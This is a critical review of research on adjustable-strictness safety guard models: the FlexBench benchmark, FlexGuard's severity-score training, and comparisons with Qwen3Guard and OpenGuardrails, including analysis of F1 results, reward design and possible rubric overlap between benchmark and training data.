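FlexBench (February 2026) is a benchmark for testing guards under the three policies from the burglary example. Ding and colleagues built it from 2,000 prompts and 2,000 prompt-response pairs, all in English and drawn from existing safety datasets. Each item has one of five severity tiers: benign, low, moderate, high or extreme. The strict policy treats only benign items as safe, the moderate policy also allows the low tier, and the loose policy allows the moderate tier too.

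A language model drafted a harm category and a tier for each item, with a reason based on a written rubric. Five annotators then checked and corrected the drafts, and in a second round each reviewed a different part of the data. A senior annotator settled disagreements. This raised the annotators' speed from about 25 items an hour to 90. The model's labels agreed with the human ones on 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of responses, so applying the rubric takes a good deal of judgement. The paper doesn't report agreement among the annotators, who saw the model's drafts before deciding.

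Ding and colleagues tuned a separate threshold for each policy on 400 held-out items. For general chat models such as GPT-5 and ByteDance's Doubao-1.8, they instead wrote instructions for each policy. For BingoGuard, which outputs severity levels, they chose a cut-off among those levels. The table shows F1 on prompts, with results for both ways of setting thresholds for FlexGuard, the team's own guard.

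| Guard | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| BingoGuard 8B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Doubao-1.8 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| FlexGuard, thresholds from the rubric | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| FlexGuard, thresholds from held-out data | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Flagging everything | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

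Qwen3Guard's F1 fell by 16 points, or 19.2%, from its best policy to its worst. Part of the drop comes from the mix of prompts, although the paper attributes such drops to guards that can't adapt to a change in strictness. Half of the prompts are harmful under the strict policy, 37.5% under the moderate one and 25% under the loose one, and F1 falls as that share falls, even if recall and FPR stay the same. If Qwen3Guard's strict result came from a recall of 0.83 and an FPR of 17%, the same rates would give an F1 of about 0.71 under the loose policy.

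Comparing guards under the same policy avoids this problem. FlexGuard and Qwen3Guard score almost the same under the strict policy, but FlexGuard leads by 11 points under the loose one. This is what to expect if both guards separate benign prompts from the rest equally well, but FlexGuard ranks the rest better by severity.

The tuning of the rival guards is less convincing. On responses under the moderate policy, WildGuard's tuned F1 was 0.545, the same as for flagging everything, while its untuned verdicts scored 0.775. A threshold sweep that maximised F1 on similar data should have come at least close to 0.775, so the procedure probably went wrong for this guard. Qwen3Guard also did slightly better on responses without tuning, if "controversial" counted as safe. FlexGuard's lead on responses is then fairly small, with an average F1 over the three policies of 0.80 against Qwen3Guard's 0.78.

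### How FlexGuard learns a severity score

FlexGuard is built on Qwen3-8B, an open chat model, and writes out its reasoning, a harm category and a whole-number severity score from 0 to 100. Public training sets mostly have only safe and unsafe labels, so Ding and colleagues had to create severity scores. They had another ByteDance model, Doubao-1.6-Pro, score the training examples using a rubric. The rubric divides the scale into five bands of 20 points, one for each tier, and bases scores on features such as how clear the intent is and whether the text asks for usable steps. Doubao's scores rose fairly consistently with human severity ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for prompts and 0.81 for responses.

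The judge's scores sometimes contradicted the original labels, so the team rescaled them to 0–40 for examples labelled safe and 40–100 for those labelled unsafe. A score of 50 becomes 20 if the example was labelled safe and 70 if it was labelled unsafe. This raised agreement with human annotators on prompts from 69.9% to 72.1%, but it also makes the severity scores depend partly on the old policy. An example labelled unsafe that the judge scored at 35, in the low band, gets a training target of 61, in the high band.

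Training has two stages. FlexGuard first learns to imitate the judge's reasoning and scores. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for getting closer to the target score r:

reward = category reward + 2 − 4 × |predicted score − r| / max(r, 100 − r)

The category reward is 1 for the right category and −1 for a wrong one. If the target is 80 and FlexGuard answers 60 with the right category, the reward is 1 + 2 − 1 = 2. If it answers 0 with the right category, the reward is −1. A small error therefore lowers the reward much less than a large one, which wouldn't be possible if the reward depended only on safe-or-unsafe verdicts.

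An operator can use the rubric's thresholds, which are 20 for the strict policy, 40 for the moderate one and 60 for the loose one. The operator can instead sweep the threshold on labelled held-out data and pick the value with the highest F1. The rubric's thresholds need no labelled data and gave an average F1 on prompts of 0.80, compared with 0.82 for the sweep. The largest gap was on responses under the loose policy, where the sweep raised F1 from 0.77 to 0.82. The squeezing step may explain this gap, because it pushes many unsafe examples above 60.

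The ablations, which remove or replace parts of the training, support the idea that severity information is what matters. The table covers prompts.

| Training | Average F1 | Worst F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and unsafe labels only | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Random scores, low for safe and high for unsafe | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Judge's scores, squeezed to fit the labels | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Reinforcement learning with the category reward only | 0.70 | 0.60 |
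| Full training | 0.82 | 0.78 |

Training on random scores gives the guard a continuous scale but no information about which unsafe prompts are worse, and it hardly changes the average. The judge's scores add 13 points to that. Reinforcement learning adds another 4, but only if the reward includes the score. (The paper also tests the judge's unsqueezed scores, but prints a worst F1 above the average, so at least one of those figures is wrong.)

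These results are all F1 scores, so they don't show how FlexGuard would perform at an FPR of 1%. FlexGuard generates written reasoning and then a numerical score. When Chegini and colleagues obtained scores this way, too many were tied to set a threshold finely. FlexGuard's training may reduce the number of ties, but checking this would require counting its distinct scores.

### A shared rubric

FlexGuard's advantage may come partly from having learned the benchmark's own definition of severity. Ding and colleagues used the same rubric prompts and the same five tiers to draft FlexBench's labels and to score FlexGuard's training data. About a third of FlexBench's prompts also come from the test portions of WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0, whose training portions FlexGuard trained on. The team removed exact duplicates, but prompts similar in style and topic remain.

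The same model may have drafted both sets of labels. The paper reports agreement of 69.9% and 63.2% for FlexBench's drafts, and the same two figures for Doubao-1.6-Pro on 1,000 training examples that people labelled from scratch. Two separate measurements are unlikely to match exactly, so one pair of figures may be a copy of the other.

The competing models had less help adapting to each policy. Guards such as WildGuard were trained on other definitions of harm, and adjusting their thresholds with a few hundred held-out examples doesn't change the order of their scores. The chat models received short instructions instead of the full rubric. As printed, the strict and moderate instructions for prompts contain the same decision rule, as do the moderate and loose instructions for responses, so GPT-5 could hardly adapt to those changes in policy.

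The results are worth taking seriously for two reasons. Human annotators corrected the draft labels, so FlexGuard couldn't score well just by copying the judge's mistakes. And an operator wants a classifier that has learned the rubric if the rubric matches the service's policy. But the advantage may not carry over to a policy that someone else wrote.

FlexGuard is competitive on older benchmarks, which have their own safe and unsafe labels, but its large lead appears only on the benchmark that shares its rubric. Its average F1 on five sets of prompts was 84.0%, the same as Qwen3Guard's in its loose mode and just below BingoGuard's 84.4%. On six sets of responses it came first, at 88.3%, but Qwen3Guard was within a point. The older benchmarks can't show whether the shared rubric explains the large lead, because their labels don't measure severity. A better test would have different annotators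 rank prompts under an independent policy, and would give GPT-5 the full rubric and ask it for a score from 0 to 100.

### Fixed modes and an adjustable threshold

Qwen3Guard handles differences in policy with its middle label, "controversial". To create the label, the Qwen Team split the training data in two and trained a stricter and a more permissive model on each half by varying the proportion of safe examples (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). Each pair then labelled the other half, and examples on which the two models disagreed became controversial. The label therefore marks prompts near the boundary between safe and unsafe, which may be mild or just hard to judge. Operators count these prompts as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode.

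The choice of mode can matter more than the choice of guard. For the 8B model, F1 on the Aegis prompts was 91.4% in strict mode and 76.0% in loose mode, while on OpenAI's moderation dataset it was 68.8% in strict mode and 81.3% in loose mode. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) includes a multilingual comparison in which loose mode scored 87.1% and strict mode 78.9%. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives a headline average of 90.0% for English prompts, using whichever mode did better on each benchmark. Either mode used throughout would average about 86%, so an operator needs to know which mode suits the service to get the benefit.

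Wang and Li object in their paper on OpenGuardrails (October 2025) that this design makes an operator accept or reject all controversial content together, and that a separate label creates work for human reviewers. For each request, OpenGuardrails instead lets the operator set a threshold on the probability of "unsafe" and choose which harm categories to check.

Their complaint about having only two settings is fair, but Qwen3Guard can have an adjustable threshold. They argue that it can't because it writes its verdict inside a line of text, yet the verdict is still a word with a probability, a few tokens into the answer, and Ding and colleagues did tune thresholds for it. On FlexBench prompts, the tuned thresholds beat the better fixed mode by less than half a point of F1 under the strict and loose policies, and by about 4 points under the moderate policy, which lies between the two modes.

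OpenGuardrails controls strictness with a threshold on probability, so it enforces looser policies correctly only if less severe prompts get lower probabilities. Wang and Li don't test this. They report one F1 per benchmark, with no threshold sweep or severity labels. They also write that higher sensitivity acts on weaker signals but assign "high" a threshold of 0.7 and "low" one of 0.3, so the direction of the setting is unclear. Their comparison with Qwen3Guard conflicts with the Qwen Team's results. On the English prompts in RTP-LX, a multilingual set, they list the 8B model's F1 as 91.5% in strict mode and 91.6% in loose mode, whereas the Qwen Team reported 92.1% and 74.8%.

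The other evidence is anecdotal. Wang, the company's chief executive, told the news site Help Net Security that customers use the default settings for a week and then adjust them. One customer, which handles complaints, uses a low sensitivity for profanity so that the system flags "only the most severe insults". This treats confidence as a measure of severity, but a common swear word may score 0.99 while a vicious insult in unusual words scores 0.6. A high threshold would then flag the swear word and miss the insult.

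An operator can check for this by labelling a few dozen prompts in each severity tier and recording the share flagged in each tier as the threshold rises. With a score like guard X's, the share falls first in the low tier and last in the extreme tier, while with guard Y's it falls in all the tiers together.

A single severity score can't enforce every pair of policies, even if it is perfect. Raising its threshold only removes prompts from the flagged set, so the looser policy must allow everything the stricter one allows. Ding and colleagues use adult content to introduce the problem, since X permits it if users label it and some Reddit communities restrict it. If one service permits adult content but forbids mild insults, and another does the reverse, they need separate thresholds for the two categories. OpenGuardrails handles the simplest version of this problem by allowing a different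 choice of categories for each request, and Google lets customers set a different blocking level for each category.
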